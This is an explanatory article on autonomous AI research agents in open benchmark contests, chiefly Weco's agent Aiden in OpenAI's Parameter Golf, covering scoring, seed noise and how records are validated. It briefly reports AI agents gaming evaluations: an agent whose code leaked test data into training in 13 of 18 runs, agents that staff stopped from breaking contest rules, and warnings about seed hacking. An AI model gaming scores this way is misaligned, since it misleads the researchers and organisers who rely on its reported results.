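# Autonomous AI research agents in open benchmark competitions: records, reproduction and the trust of other researchers

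## Open machine-learning contests and what counts as a record

In an open machine-learning contest, the organisers publish a dataset, a starting program and a scoring method for a fixed task, and anyone may submit code to try to beat the best result so far. In 2026 AI agents that choose, run and submit their own experiments became some of the most productive entrants. According to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026), OpenAI accepted 47 entries on the record track of its contest Parameter Golf, and seven of them came from Aiden, an agent that the company Weco built. The significance of such a tally depends on how the contest works and what its organisers count as a record.

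### How entrants build on one another

A contest's code is kept in a shared online repository, usually on GitHub. An entrant copies it, changes the training program, runs the new version and opens a pull request, which is a public proposal to add code. The maintainers can discuss the proposal, accept (merge) it or close it. A record is a submission that the organisers accept as having the best valid score at the time it was submitted. Each record gets a row on the leaderboard, the public ranking.

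Because every entry is open, later entrants usually start from the strongest code they can find. OpenAI's retrospective, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, notes that many submissions were small changes to existing top scorers. For example, CodeSOTA's *PR #1394 · SP8192 + GPTQ Embeddings + Depth Recurrence + SDClip* traces pull request 1394, from April 2026, to an earlier entry, number 1218, and to techniques from two others, 1204 and 1217. Two later entries extended 1394 directly, and a third reused one of its techniques. A new record holder contributes the margin over the previous record, and the rest of the score comes from earlier entries.

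### Validation loss and bits per byte

Parameter Golf and the NanoGPT speedrun, the two contests with the most evidence on agents, both concern language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a tokenizer splits text into them. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The validation loss is the average loss over text held out from training. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. At the speedrun's target validation loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27.

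Loss per token is a poor yardstick when two models cut text differently, since a long token is harder to guess than a short one but covers more text. Bits per byte (BPB) corrects for this. It is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text, and a byte is roughly one English character:

BPB = (loss in nats per token × tokens) / (bytes × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a study of the contest's 2,037 pull requests, reports that one token covers about 2.4 bytes of text with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. A model with the small vocabulary and a loss of 2.04 nats per token has a total loss of 2,040 nats over 1,000 tokens, which cover about 2,400 bytes. Its score is therefore 2,040 / (2,400 × 0.693), or 1.23 bits per byte (BPB). A model with the large vocabulary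 and a loss of 2.90 nats per token is better despite its higher loss per token, because its 1,000 tokens cover about 3,700 bytes and its score is 2,900 / (3,700 × 0.693), or 1.13 BPB.

The byte count is in the denominator, so code that counts too many bytes lowers the score without any change in the model.

### The two contests

| | Parameter Golf | Speedrun, main track | Speedrun, optimizer track |
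|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 MB file, 10 minutes of training, 8 H100 GPUs, FineWeb text | Loss target of 3.28, 8 H100 GPUs, FineWeb tokens | Loss target of 3.28, model, data |
| Score | Bits per byte | Training time | Training steps |
| Starting point | 1.2244 BPB | 45 minutes | 3,325 steps |

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026 to engage the research community and find people to hire. Entrants had to train the best language model they could in 10 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, and fit the compressed model and its training code into 16 MB. The text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. More than 1,000 participants made over 2,000 submissions, with the help of $1 million in computing time from the cloud company Runpod. A separate nonrecord track took experimental entries, which OpenAI judged more on technical interest than on score.

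The baseline was a deliberately simple nine-layer model that scored 1.2244 BPB. By the deadline the best verified score was 1.058, a fall of 13.6%. Part of that fall came from a change in how models were evaluated. The baseline's evaluation code cut the validation text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had to predict the first tokens of every block with almost no context. Entrants switched to a sliding window that gave each scored token 960 tokens of preceding text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar calculate that this lowered the score by 0.032 BPB with the model unchanged, about a fifth of the whole improvement.

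Most scores in the contest are also only claims. Among 1,810 distinct submissions, the same study found 61 with a leaderboard score that OpenAI had verified. For 1,268 others the best available source was a number that the entrant had typed into a data file. (Jiang's figure of 47 covers the record track alone.)

The NanoGPT speedrun is older and has no deadline. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started it in 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* preserves its rules as they stood in early 2025. The task is to train a network to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb as fast as possible, using eight H100s. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had taken 45 minutes to reach that loss in his replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Entrants brought the time below three minutes by January 2025. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a project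 that uses AI for AI research had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

Speedrun entrants may change almost anything except the streams of training and validation tokens, so plain validation loss is enough to compare their runs. In January 2025 one of the fastest early runs reached the target in 2.77 minutes, but it stayed off the list because it used a different tokenizer. Jordan called it very interesting but technically outside the rules. Recorded times also depend on the timing and compiler rules. After record 21, Jordan changed what the timing included and banned a slow compiler setting, and the same code's time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

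On the optimizer track, entrants may change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text) and related settings such as the learning rate and the initial weights. The score is the number of steps needed to reach the target. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that methods that are slow in wall-clock time are still welcome if they need fewer steps. The starting point is a tuned version of Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and a colleague introduced in the speedrun's third record.

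A standing objection is that gains on such small models may not carry over to large ones. Jordan concedes that some speedrun methods probably will not. But when he scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters, the model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. These cases show that some gains carry over, but researchers cannot tell from the leaderboard which ones will.

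### Seeds and lucky runs

Training involves random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so runs of the same code with different seeds end at slightly different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation with sets of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. The limited size of the validation text also adds noise, but the seed accounted for most of the uncertainty when *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) tested a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds.

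In the contests, scores vary less between seeds, but the margins are also smaller. The write-up of pull request 1394, *Record* (2026), reports a mean of 1.08563 BPB over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Seed 1234 scored 1.08463 and seed 42 scored 1.08664. That gap of 0.002 is more than a quarter of the improvement that all entrants together made in the contest's last eight days.

Suppose an entrant ran that code with 20 seeds and published only the best run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 falls on average about 1.9 standard deviations (here 0.0013 BPB) below the mean. The entrant would appear to have made progress without changing the code, and anyone who ran it with a fresh seed should still expect the mean score of 1.08563. Similarly, an agent that tries hundreds of code changes, runs each one once and keeps every change that scores better will keep some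 that were merely lucky.

Organisers therefore require repeated runs. On the speedrun's main track, entrants must supply enough logs to show at p < 0.01 that their mean loss is 3.28 or lower. (If the true mean were above the target, logs that good would turn up less than once in a hundred times.) The optimizer track has a simple formula, which *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) sets out:

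(3.28 − mean loss) × √n ≥ 0.004

Here n is the number of seeds. The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.0013, so a single run has to reach 3.276, three standard deviations below the target. Four runs need an average of 3.278, and 16 need 3.279. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an account by an AI company that entered agents on this track, says the rule is meant to prevent "seed hacking". Parameter Golf had its own significance rule for records.

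A formula of this kind protects against luck only if entrants report all their runs, because someone who tries many batches of seeds and submits the best batch is still selecting for luck. Fresh seeds are the better safeguard. After its agent's search ended, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* measured the chosen optimizer again on two seeds the search had not used.

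### The loop of an autonomous research agent

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them, reads the results and decides what to try next, with little human direction. Karpathy's autoresearch is a well-known minimal version. According to *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), the agent modifies training code, runs a fixed-length experiment, keeps or discards the change and records the outcome, all unattended overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes made a larger model train 11% faster.

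*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) breaks one pass of such a loop into steps:

1. The agent reads the log of all earlier experiments.
2. It proposes a hypothesis that changes one thing, with a written reason and relevant literature.
3. It edits the code and checks that the new version stays within the parameter and compute budget.
4. It writes the plan into the log, submits one job and stops until the job ends.
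5. It reads the main score, compares it with the best version so far, and commits or discards the change.

One change at a time is slow, but the agent can then attribute each result to a single cause, apart from seed noise.

An agent's harness is the set of instructions, tools and files it works with. Prime Intellect's harness was a set of text files with the contest rules, the mission, the current plan and a running log from which a fresh session could resume. The harness in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), which used a group of specialised agents on Parameter Golf, enforced the size and time limits automatically and let the agents search the web and a local library of other entrants' pull requests. An agent can be autonomous in this sense and still borrow heavily. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*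 also points out that when a harness is purpose-built, its contribution to a good score is hard to separate from the ability of the underlying model.

A person using a coding assistant still picks the hypothesis, reads the result and chooses the next step, while the assistant writes code and perhaps runs it. The vast majority of Parameter Golf's submitters mentioned using agents, so AI help there is no sign of autonomy. Autonomy depends on who decides on the next experiment, and it is a matter of degree. Prime Intellect's staff, for example, intervened about 100 times over roughly 10,000 runs, mostly to ask what an agent was doing but sometimes to stop it from breaking the rules or to turn it away from a method it had fixed on. Other researchers can judge how much a human steered the search only from its logs, because the submitted code looks the same either way.

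### Acceptance, reproduction, validity, reuse and originality

A record establishes that the organisers accepted a result. A researcher who wants to rely on it has more to find out.

Reproduction means that someone other than the submitter runs the code and gets the same score within the noise. OpenAI reports that it independently reproduced every entry accepted onto the record-track leaderboard. The many self-reported scores in the contest have no such assurance.

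A score is valid if it was obtained within the rules and measures what the contest was meant to measure. Reproducing a score cannot show that it is valid, because a scoring bug yields the same wrong number on every machine. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 submissions with scores below 0.9 BPB because they suspected that validation data had leaked into the models. In test-time training, where the code updates the model during evaluation, validity can depend on the order of scoring and training. OpenAI accepted pull request 77, which scored the model on each passage before training on it. Training on a passage first would have shown the model the answers before it was scored.

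Reuse of a result by other entrants is evidence that they found it useful, but they can all make the same mistake. When submissions outside the guidelines posted unusually strong scores, OpenAI saw other agents copy the ideas and develop them further. A technique's popularity is also a weak guide to how much it helps. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared submissions with and without each technique, and many techniques appeared to help a great deal. Among the 429 submissions below 1.10 BPB, however, nearly all of those gains shrank towards zero, because popular techniques had mostly spread while all the code was improving. The clearest exception was n-gram backoff, an old method that predicts from counts of short token sequences, but only 28 submissions used it. The comparison is observational and relies largely on self-reported scores, so it is better evidence against the popular techniques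 than for n-gram backoff.

The evidence for a submission's originality is its provenance, the record of where its ideas and code came from. Organisers can misjudge originality. OpenAI's retrospective lists two features of pull request 65, SmearGate and BigramHash, as mechanisms added "from scratch", yet the NanoGPT speedrun's code had a smear module and a bigram hash embedding before Parameter Golf opened. An agent can also improve a score without any new idea. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests that ability separately. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent receives the script of one speedrun record, with or without hints, and must reproduce the next improvement people made.

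## Aiden, the agent with the most records in Parameter Golf

In about 22 days in spring 2026, Aiden set seven Parameter Golf records, more than twice as many as any other contributor. Its developer, Weco, sells AI agents for improving code and models. Weco's chief executive, Jiang (2026), presented these results on 1 July in the conference talk *An AI Agent Became the #1 Contributor in OpenAI's Hiring Challenge*. Most of the detailed figures come from Weco, which has a commercial interest in them, but some can be compared with the pull requests, OpenAI's statements and rival entrants' comments.

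### How Aiden works

Aiden follows AIDE, an earlier Weco agent that wrote and improved machine-learning code through a tree search. When OpenAI introduced MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, AIDE with the o1-preview model was the best setup it tested. Aiden is a newer prototype in which several agents work together, and it publishes its results as well as optimising a score. AI Engineer describes the process in roughly these steps:

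1. Aiden reads research papers, other entrants' pull requests and the logs of its own experiments.
2. It forms ideas and tests them by training and scoring models on a single node of H100 processors.
3. It puts promising results through a quality gate, which checks that the code follows all the rules and that the gain is real rather than noise.
4. If a result passes, Aiden opens a pull request, which the organisers can review and other entrants can build on.
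5. It reflects on its work and rewrites its own prompts and tools.

Jiang did not explain how the quality gate separates real gains from noise. The pull requests give some idea, since they typically include results from three seeds, the size of each compressed model and a checklist of the contest's rules.

The gate missed some packaging errors. *Record*, the write-up of pull request 1060, shows two corrections after submission on 29 March. The first logs came from a longer version of the training program than the submitted one, so Aiden's account reran all three seeds with the submitted version and got practically the same mean, 1.1122 BPB. It then replaced a log extract that included error messages from an earlier launch. Neither mistake affected the score, but both made the submission harder for outsiders to check.

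A gate of this kind can also pass a score that is wrong from the start. Weco had this problem in another project, where it used an agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve data preparation for a fraud detector. In the first version of the code, a single function handled both the training and test data. The scores looked excellent, but AI Engineer reports 13 cases in 18 runs where information from the test data had leaked into training. Weco then split the code into one function that received only training data and another that applied the result to new data. It found no leaks in 18 further runs, though Jiang conceded that an agent could still cheat if it tried.

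### What OpenAI and other entrants confirm

OpenAI reproduced the record-track entries and checked that each was a record when its author submitted it. It highlighted nine record-track submissions, including pull request 1060. This entry used full Hessian GPTQ, a way of compressing a trained model. GPTQ rounds weights to fewer bits and adjusts those not yet rounded to make up for the error, using statistics (the Hessian) on how sensitive the output is to each weight. OpenAI notes that the entry built on pull request 634, by the entrant raahilshah, and praises it for extending earlier work into "a stronger compression path".

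OpenAI credits the entry to a GitHub account, dexhunter, and does not mention Aiden or Weco. OpenAI therefore confirmed the scores and the records, but not that an autonomous agent produced them. That claim comes from Weco and the account's owner, a Weco engineer who built the agent. dexhunter writes on a GitHub profile that "Aiden files under my account". Unlike Prime Intellect, Jiang did not report how many times staff intervened in the agent's work.

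In the discussion under the organisers' last leaderboard update, a rival entrant called codemath3000 described dexhunter as the contributor with the most records.

Codemath3000 also won the contest. In *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*, cocohearts (2026) accepted codemath3000's pull request 2135, and Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* gives its score as 1.0565 BPB. That is slightly better than 1.058, the best verified score by Paudel and Sheshappanavar's count. Aiden's best record was 1.0645, a mean over five seeds, and its folder in the contest's repository is dated 22 April. Aiden set the most records, but other entrants set the last ones after that date, lowering the best score by another 0.008 BPB.

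The account had also claimed a lower score, 1.05733, in *Record*, the write-up of its pull request 1693. This entry used a tokenizer trained on text without capital letters, and the organisers had not yet decided whether to allow that. It does not appear to be among the seven records, since its score would then be Aiden's best. In *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, by cocohearts, the organisers included Aiden's pull request 1626 but left out 1797 because of problems with validity or provenance.

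### Checking Weco's figures

Jiang says that Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days on one H100 node, or one every 24 minutes. This is plausible, because a run of pull request 1736, one of Aiden's records, took about 10 minutes to train and nearly seven to evaluate. At that speed, a node with eight H100s could have completed 1,300 full-length runs if it was rarely idle. Aiden ran about 186 experiments per record, and with that many attempts some results could easily look good by chance, so the repeated seeds in each submission are important.

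According to Jiang, Aiden used at most 4% of the contest's total computing power and set 15% of the records. AI Engineer adds that the 4% refers to visible compute, which doesn't include everything entrants spent. Runpod says that entrants used $249,550 of the $1 million in credits it offered. In notes linked from *Record*, the write-up of 1736, another entrant budgeted about $10 for a full run of a model based on Aiden's code. At that price, 1,300 runs would cost $13,000, or about 5% of the credits used. Some entrants presumably also paid for computing time themselves, which would make Aiden's share smaller, so 4% is about right. Comparing Aiden's share of compute with its share of records is still a poor measure of efficiency. The compute figures cover training runs but not the language models that drive an agent, and the other entrants' spending includes beginners' runs and experimental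 work that was never aimed at a record.

Jiang's comparison of acceptance rates is harder to reconcile with the other figures. He reports that 28% of Aiden's submissions reached the leaderboard, which with seven records implies about 25 submissions. He says this rate is roughly six times the community's average, which his slide gives as 4.7%. But 47 records in about 2,000 submissions is an average of 2.35%, and 28% is about 12 times that. An average of 4.7% would correspond to 47 records in 1,000 submissions. He may have counted only attempts at the record, or used a narrower count of pull requests (Runpod reports just over 1,100). He may instead have divided by the number of participants, which was also about 1,000.

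Aiden is well ahead of the average under any of these readings. A fair comparison would leave out the nonrecord track and treat withdrawn submissions the same way for everyone. Codemath3000 mentions that dexhunter had several times submitted a record candidate and closed it when it did not work out. If Jiang left such entries out of Aiden's total but kept them in the community's, the gap would look larger than it was.

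The sources also differ slightly in their record counts. Jiang counts 47 in total, while the engineer's profile counts 46 entries in the official record directory. The profile gives the runner-up two records in one place and the best human three in another. Jiang's chart also gives the runner-up, aquariouseworkman, three. According to the profile, the organisers merged eight of Aiden's pull requests, seven of which stand as records. These differences don't change the ranking, and Aiden holds about 15% of the records with either total.

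### How much other entrants built on Aiden's work

Jiang suggests that reuse by other participants may be a more important test than the organisers' approval. He measures reuse by adapting the h-index, a common measure of how often other researchers cite an academic's papers. A contributor's PR h-index is the largest number h such that h of their pull requests each have at least h citations.

Suppose a contributor has five pull requests with 12, 9, 4, 4 and 1 citations. The index is 4 because four of them have at least four citations. An index of 5 would require all five to have at least five citations, and only two do. The index would still be 4 if the first pull request had 500 citations, because a high index requires many submissions that others cite repeatedly.

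Aiden's index was 10 and the next contributor's was 7. Since the organisers merged only eight of Aiden's pull requests, at least two of the ten behind its score were not merged. The index can therefore count ideas that influenced others without becoming records, as well as work that the organisers rejected.

Jiang does not say in his talk how he counted citations, and the method could make a large difference. A pull request's page on GitHub lists mentions of it, including those in the notes that entrants attach to changes in their own copies of the code. The page for Aiden's pull request 1736 shows more than 25 such notes from a single entrant, leon2k2k2k, who used it as the starting point for a series of experiments. These notes would add more than 25 citations to a count of mentions, but only one to a count of people who reused the code.

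CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* points out that successive records can come from different lines of code. For instance, Aiden's 1514 lists 1413 as its direct predecessor, while the better-scoring 1530 derives from 1523 and includes work from two other entries. Counting each new record on the leaderboard as a citation of the previous one would therefore include citations that don't exist.

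Self-citation could also have raised Aiden's index. The parent of 1514 in that example, number 1413, is also Aiden's, and 1693 builds on its earlier entries 1626 and 1670. Jiang does not say whether he removed such links. In a hypothetical case where each of Aiden's ten pull requests had exactly ten citations, including three from Aiden itself, removing the self-citations would lower its index from 10 to 7, level with the runner-up.

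A citation also doesn't show that a person judged the work to be good. Nearly all of leon2k2k2k's notes list Anthropic's Claude as a co-author, and so do several citations of pull request 1060. The agents may have chosen what to reuse, or they may only have written up a human's choice. If many agents search the same public list for the lowest score and copy the code behind it, a high citation count partly reflects how they search.

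Some of the reuse was slight. *Record*, a submission that combined 1060 with an earlier entry, changed how many seconds of the training budget it reserved for compression. It scored 1.1133 BPB, which was worse than Aiden's 1.1122. Other attempts suggest that entrants found the code useful. After adding several techniques to 1060 and scoring 1.1151, icryo decided to go back to Aiden's exact code. Codemath3000 built on 1797, fixed its validity problem and reached 1.0611, which was the best score on the leaderboard for a time.

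### One record from start to finish

Jiang's main example of how Aiden works is pull request 1736, which the organisers merged on 29 April. It started from pull request 1626, an earlier Aiden record with a score of 1.0719 BPB.

The first addition was gated attention. A language model's attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. A gate multiplies each head's output by a number that depends on the current input, so the model can reduce the output of a head that isn't helping. Researchers working on Alibaba's Qwen models had tested the method at a much larger scale. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compares over 30 variants in models of up to 15 billion parameters and finds that a gate placed just after the attention calculation consistently helps.

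| Version | BPB | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aiden's earlier record, 1626 | 1.0719 | Valid |
| With gated attention | 1.0680 | Invalid: file over 16 MB |
| With the gate compressed | 1.0718 | Valid, almost no gain |
| With the CaseOps tokenizer | 1.0655 | Valid, new record |

The gate improved the score by 0.0039, but its extra parameters pushed the file over the 16 MB limit. Aiden then used quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. This brought the file back under the limit but erased almost all of the improvement.

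The size of the gate supports Jiang's explanation. The gate had 4,096 weights in each of 11 layers, or about 45,000 in total, so storing each in one byte instead of two would save about 45 KB before any further compression. The final file averaged 15,975,120 bytes, only 25 KB below the limit. Aiden's own write-up of 1736 instead attributes about 40 KB of overhead to four new control tokens from the tokenizer, but at this model's width four tokens would need only about 2 KB at one byte per weight.

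The breakthrough was the CaseOps tokenizer, which OpenAI credits to another entrant, romeerp, who introduced it in pull request 1729. CaseOps converts capital letters to lowercase and records them with special tokens, so the vocabulary does not need separate entries for "house" and "House". The process is reversible, and the score still uses the byte count of the original text. Aiden combined CaseOps with the gate and the quantization, and the score fell to 1.0655.

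Jiang says that the three ideas had "a huge synergy". His chart allows a rough check. Romeerp's entry, which also started from Aiden's 1626, scored 1.0678, an improvement of 0.0041. The compressed gate alone had improved the score by 0.0001. If the two effects added up, the combination would have scored about 1.0677, but it scored 0.0022 better. That difference is about three times the standard deviation between seeds, so it is probably more than luck. But romeerp had also changed a training schedule, and Aiden may have made other adjustments. About two-thirds of the gain could have come from CaseOps without any synergy.

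AI Engineer's account says that Aiden experimented for roughly five days after it picked up the tokenizer. The contest's record folders date Aiden's starting point to 14 April, romeerp's CaseOps entry to 18 April and Aiden's new record to 19 April. These dates suggest that the five days cover the whole sequence, and that Aiden produced its combined version only about a day after CaseOps was published. This is good evidence of the agent's speed, which Jiang somewhat understates.

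Outsiders had trouble running the code. Codemath3000 reported that the published data-preparation script caused a crash during evaluation because it did not mark where documents began. Aiden's account corrected the script and explained that the reported scores came from data prepared with a different, internal method. Leon2k2k2k managed to run the code with seed 42 and scored 1.06728, compared with 1.06610 in the submission. The difference of 0.0012 exceeded the write-up's tolerance of 0.0007, but leon2k2k2k considered the scores a match.

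On 1 May leon2k2k2k raised a more serious doubt. In an audit, he or she concluded that the script's default setting would put some validation documents in the training data too, and named 1736 as the first affected entry. The audit relied on the published script, but the scored runs had used the internal one, so it does not establish that Aiden's score benefited. The auditor also listed a later entry as affected, then treated it as clean a day later. Still, readers cannot rule out the problem from the published files alone, because these do not include the preparation that produced the score.

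### Where the ideas came from

Weco traced the ideas behind Aiden's record submissions and found that almost all of them came from research papers, other Parameter Golf entrants or communities such as the NanoGPT speedrun. Aiden found some in notes by people who had given up on them because they were hard to implement, and it implemented them. Jiang says that a very small fraction were Aiden's own, mostly from its efforts to stay within the file limit. He describes even the quantization step in 1736 as an obvious next move.

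The pull requests support what he says about the borrowing. Pull request 1060 started from 549, took its data loading from 726 and credited its compression method to 634 and 1019. It also applied the attention technique XSA to all 11 layers instead of the last four, but the titles of 634 and 1019 show that both already did something similar. CodeSOTA's *PR #1413 · SP8192 + QK-Gain 5 + Legal Score-First TTT* lists two changes from the entry that 1413 built on. Aiden raised the scale setting for attention scores from 4 to 5 and added test-time training with an order of scoring and updating that an earlier entry had established.

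Exact origins are harder to establish. Jiang traces the gate in pull request 1736 to the Qwen paper, but about two days earlier Aiden's account had credited a similar gate in pull request 1693 to another entrant, MarioPaerle. That version used only 12 input values per head, and the one in 1736 was much larger, so Aiden may have gone back to the paper for the fuller design. An earlier pull request by FlashyFlash3011, in *Ultimate*, also used a gate on each attention head. Aiden could have learned of the method from any of these sources.

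It is also unclear how many of the borrowed ideas came from people. Most entrants used AI agents, so an agent may have first suggested a technique in a human entrant's pull request, and Jiang did not describe how Weco told the difference. The safest reading of his statement is that most of the ideas came from outside Aiden.

The admission makes Jiang's account more credible, because a company promoting an AI researcher might be expected to claim originality. But it also partly serves Weco's interests. AI Engineer describes a product that repeatedly writes and tests code towards a measurable goal, while engineers can add their own ideas. If execution is usually the bottleneck in research, as Jiang argues, customers have more reason to buy that product.

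Parameter Golf suited this kind of agent unusually well. Aiden could draw on working code that other entrants had published for the same small problem, and a quick automatic score showed which combinations helped. Aiden's seven records are strong evidence that it could find, implement and combine ideas faster than most entrants. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a problem where few people publish their attempts, or where a test takes months instead of 17 minutes.

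## How Parameter Golf's organisers checked 2,000 submissions

Aiden's seven records count because OpenAI's maintainers put them on the leaderboard. The contest began with a strict statistical test for new records. By late April the maintainers were using a much looser test, and they relied on an AI agent and rival entrants to help find faults in submissions.

### The published rule

A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and the entrant had to supply enough training logs to show this at p < 0.01. The p-value is the probability of results at least this good if the true improvement were no larger than the required margin. The organisers waived the statistical test for entries that only made the code faster without changing the machine learning. They also promised to examine new tokenizers more closely, and warned entrants against trying thousands of seeds and submitting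 the luckiest.

According to the contest's FAQ, OpenAI did not automatically verify every submission. It would check the top leaderboard entries over time, and it could disqualify results that nobody managed to reproduce.

The margin was in nats and the leaderboard in bits per byte, and entrants converted between them differently. In *Record*, the write-up of pull request 1787, nprime06 gives an early version's loss as 2.32794 nats per token and its score as 1.06378 BPB. At that ratio, 0.005 nats per token is about 0.0023 BPB. But alertcat (2026) put the threshold at 0.0072 BPB, which is 0.005 divided by ln 2 and would be correct if the margin were per byte. Entrants who disagreed on this point were aiming at targets that differed by a factor of three. (Alertcat's own margin was only 0.0003 BPB, too small on either reading.)

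### A worked example of the test

Suppose the old record is 2.5000 nats and an entrant's three new runs score 2.4920, 2.4935 and 2.4930. To satisfy the rule, the true mean of the new code has to be below 2.4950. All three runs are below it, and the test then goes as follows:

1. The mean of the runs is 2.4928, which is 0.00217 below the target.
2. The standard deviation of the runs is 0.00076.
3. The standard error, which is the uncertainty in the mean, is 0.00076 / √3, or 0.00044.
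4. The test statistic t is 0.00217 / 0.00044, or about 4.9.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds, because their scores may be close together by chance. The t-test allows for this through the degrees of freedom, which here are one fewer than the number of runs. With two degrees of freedom, a t of 4.9 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the claim fails. The same t would be overwhelming evidence if the entrant knew the variation between seeds exactly.

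More seeds reduce the standard error. They also improve the estimate of the variation, which lowers the t-value the entrant needs. The table assumes that extra runs leave the mean and standard deviation unchanged.

| Seeds | t | t needed for p < 0.01 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.002 |

A fourth run, costing around $10, would have been enough. But extra seeds don't help code whose true improvement is below 0.005 nats, because they only show more clearly that it falls short.

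Most entrants reported three seeds, which the maintainers treated as the minimum. Commenting on *Record : CaseOps Gated XSA NgramTilt LQER* (vaibhavmishra1, 2026), the maintainer cocohearts objected that one of the three seeds came from a different configuration. With three seeds and a typical standard deviation of 0.0007 BPB, an entry had to beat the old record by about 0.005 BPB to pass at p < 0.01. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, the best verified score improved by a total of 0.007 BPB over the contest's last eight days, which left room for about one three-seed record under the published rule.

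### Hundreds of entries a day

By 27 March, nine days after the contest opened, the numbering in OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) had reached 961. That day's entries included n-gram submissions with claimed scores as low as 0.00000035 BPB, which no valid method could reach. OpenAI reports that it received hundreds of submissions a day at peak times, too many to inspect by hand while keeping the leaderboard up to date.

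Reading the submissions was probably a bigger problem than computing power. At $10 a run, three seeds for each of 2,000 submissions would cost about $60,000, little compared with the $1 million in credits on offer. But a rerun only checks the reported score. To see whether an entry broke the rules, someone had to read its training program, its data preparation and often the earlier entries whose code it reused. Few people may have been available to do this, as codemath3000's message thanking the organisers at the end named three.

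During the contest OpenAI built a triage bot on Codex, its coding agent. The bot monitored new submissions and flagged some for human review. OpenAI does not report how many submissions the bot flagged or how many invalid entries it missed, so its accuracy is unknown. The maintainers also used Codex for the leaderboard and listed it as a co-author of their changes to the table.

Entrants did a good deal of checking themselves. For much of the contest, notapplica and a coding agent ran a bulletin that explained the leading entries. NathanMaine, in *Parameter Golf — Experiment Lab*, charted at least 793 scored submissions and labelled their test-time training as legal or not, but warned that the labels were only an interpretation of the rules. OpenAI thinks community review tools helped less experienced entrants avoid common mistakes. The most useful reviews were often comments by rivals, who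 knew the code well and had a reason to look for errors.

Official decisions came slowly. In notes linked from *Record*, the write-up of submission 1787, the entrant sunnypatneedi wrote on 24 April that the best merged score had been 1.0810 BPB for 15 days. A question about whether the CaseOps tokenizer was legal had gone unanswered for 11 days. Entrants meanwhile kept building on one another's unreviewed work, so the maintainers later had to work out which entries had been records and in what order.

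### Leaderboard update 1899

In late April cocohearts opened update 1899, a proposal to add entries 1518, 1530, 1610, 1626, 1667 and 1784 to the leaderboard as a "p<0.25 accepted chain". It left out 1787, 1797 and 1801 because of "validity/provenance blockers".

*Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix* (cocohearts, 2026), which replaced this proposal, calls the threshold a "chronological progression cutoff". The maintainers compared each entry with the best one before it and kept the new entry if the p-value for the difference was below 0.25. This was looser than the published rule because the p-value limit was 25 times as high and the new entry did not have to be better by at least 0.005 nats.

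An entry only as good as the leading one would pass such a test a quarter of the time. If ten entrants resubmitted the leading code unchanged with fresh seeds, and the ten tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass as an improvement would be 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. At p < 0.01 it would be about 10%, even without the margin.

The excluded entries had different problems:

- **1787** came from nprime06. Another entrant, msisovic, had pointed out that it lacked a command for reproducing the runs, which nprime06 then added. Msisovic also noticed that the program stopped training just before the 600-second limit and then spent another 3.5 seconds collecting compression statistics from the training data. Nprime06 argued that this was legal because it did not update the model. Msisovic recalled an earlier ruling that entrants could use training data only within the training time,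 but expected little effect on the score.
- **1797** came from Aiden's account. It used SmearGate, which mixes information from the previous token into the current one. The training text consists of documents placed end to end, and the code failed to switch the mixing off at the boundaries, so the last token of one document affected the start of the next. Cocohearts found the error.
- **1801** had no explanation. Neither the update nor the replies to it named its author or its fault.

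The error in pull request 1797 does not seem to have improved its score. Aiden's account reported 1.06157 BPB. Aquariouseworkman's corrected version, pull request 1851, averaged 1.06145 over three seeds, a difference within the noise.

Entrants replied within a day, mostly about their own entries. Under a duplicate proposal by cocohearts, msisovic objected that submission 1518's author had improved its score after opening it, and that msisovic's own submission, 1529, had been better at the time. Codemath3000 asked to have two more submissions included, 1584, which only made the code faster, and 1855, which built on 1797 without the error.

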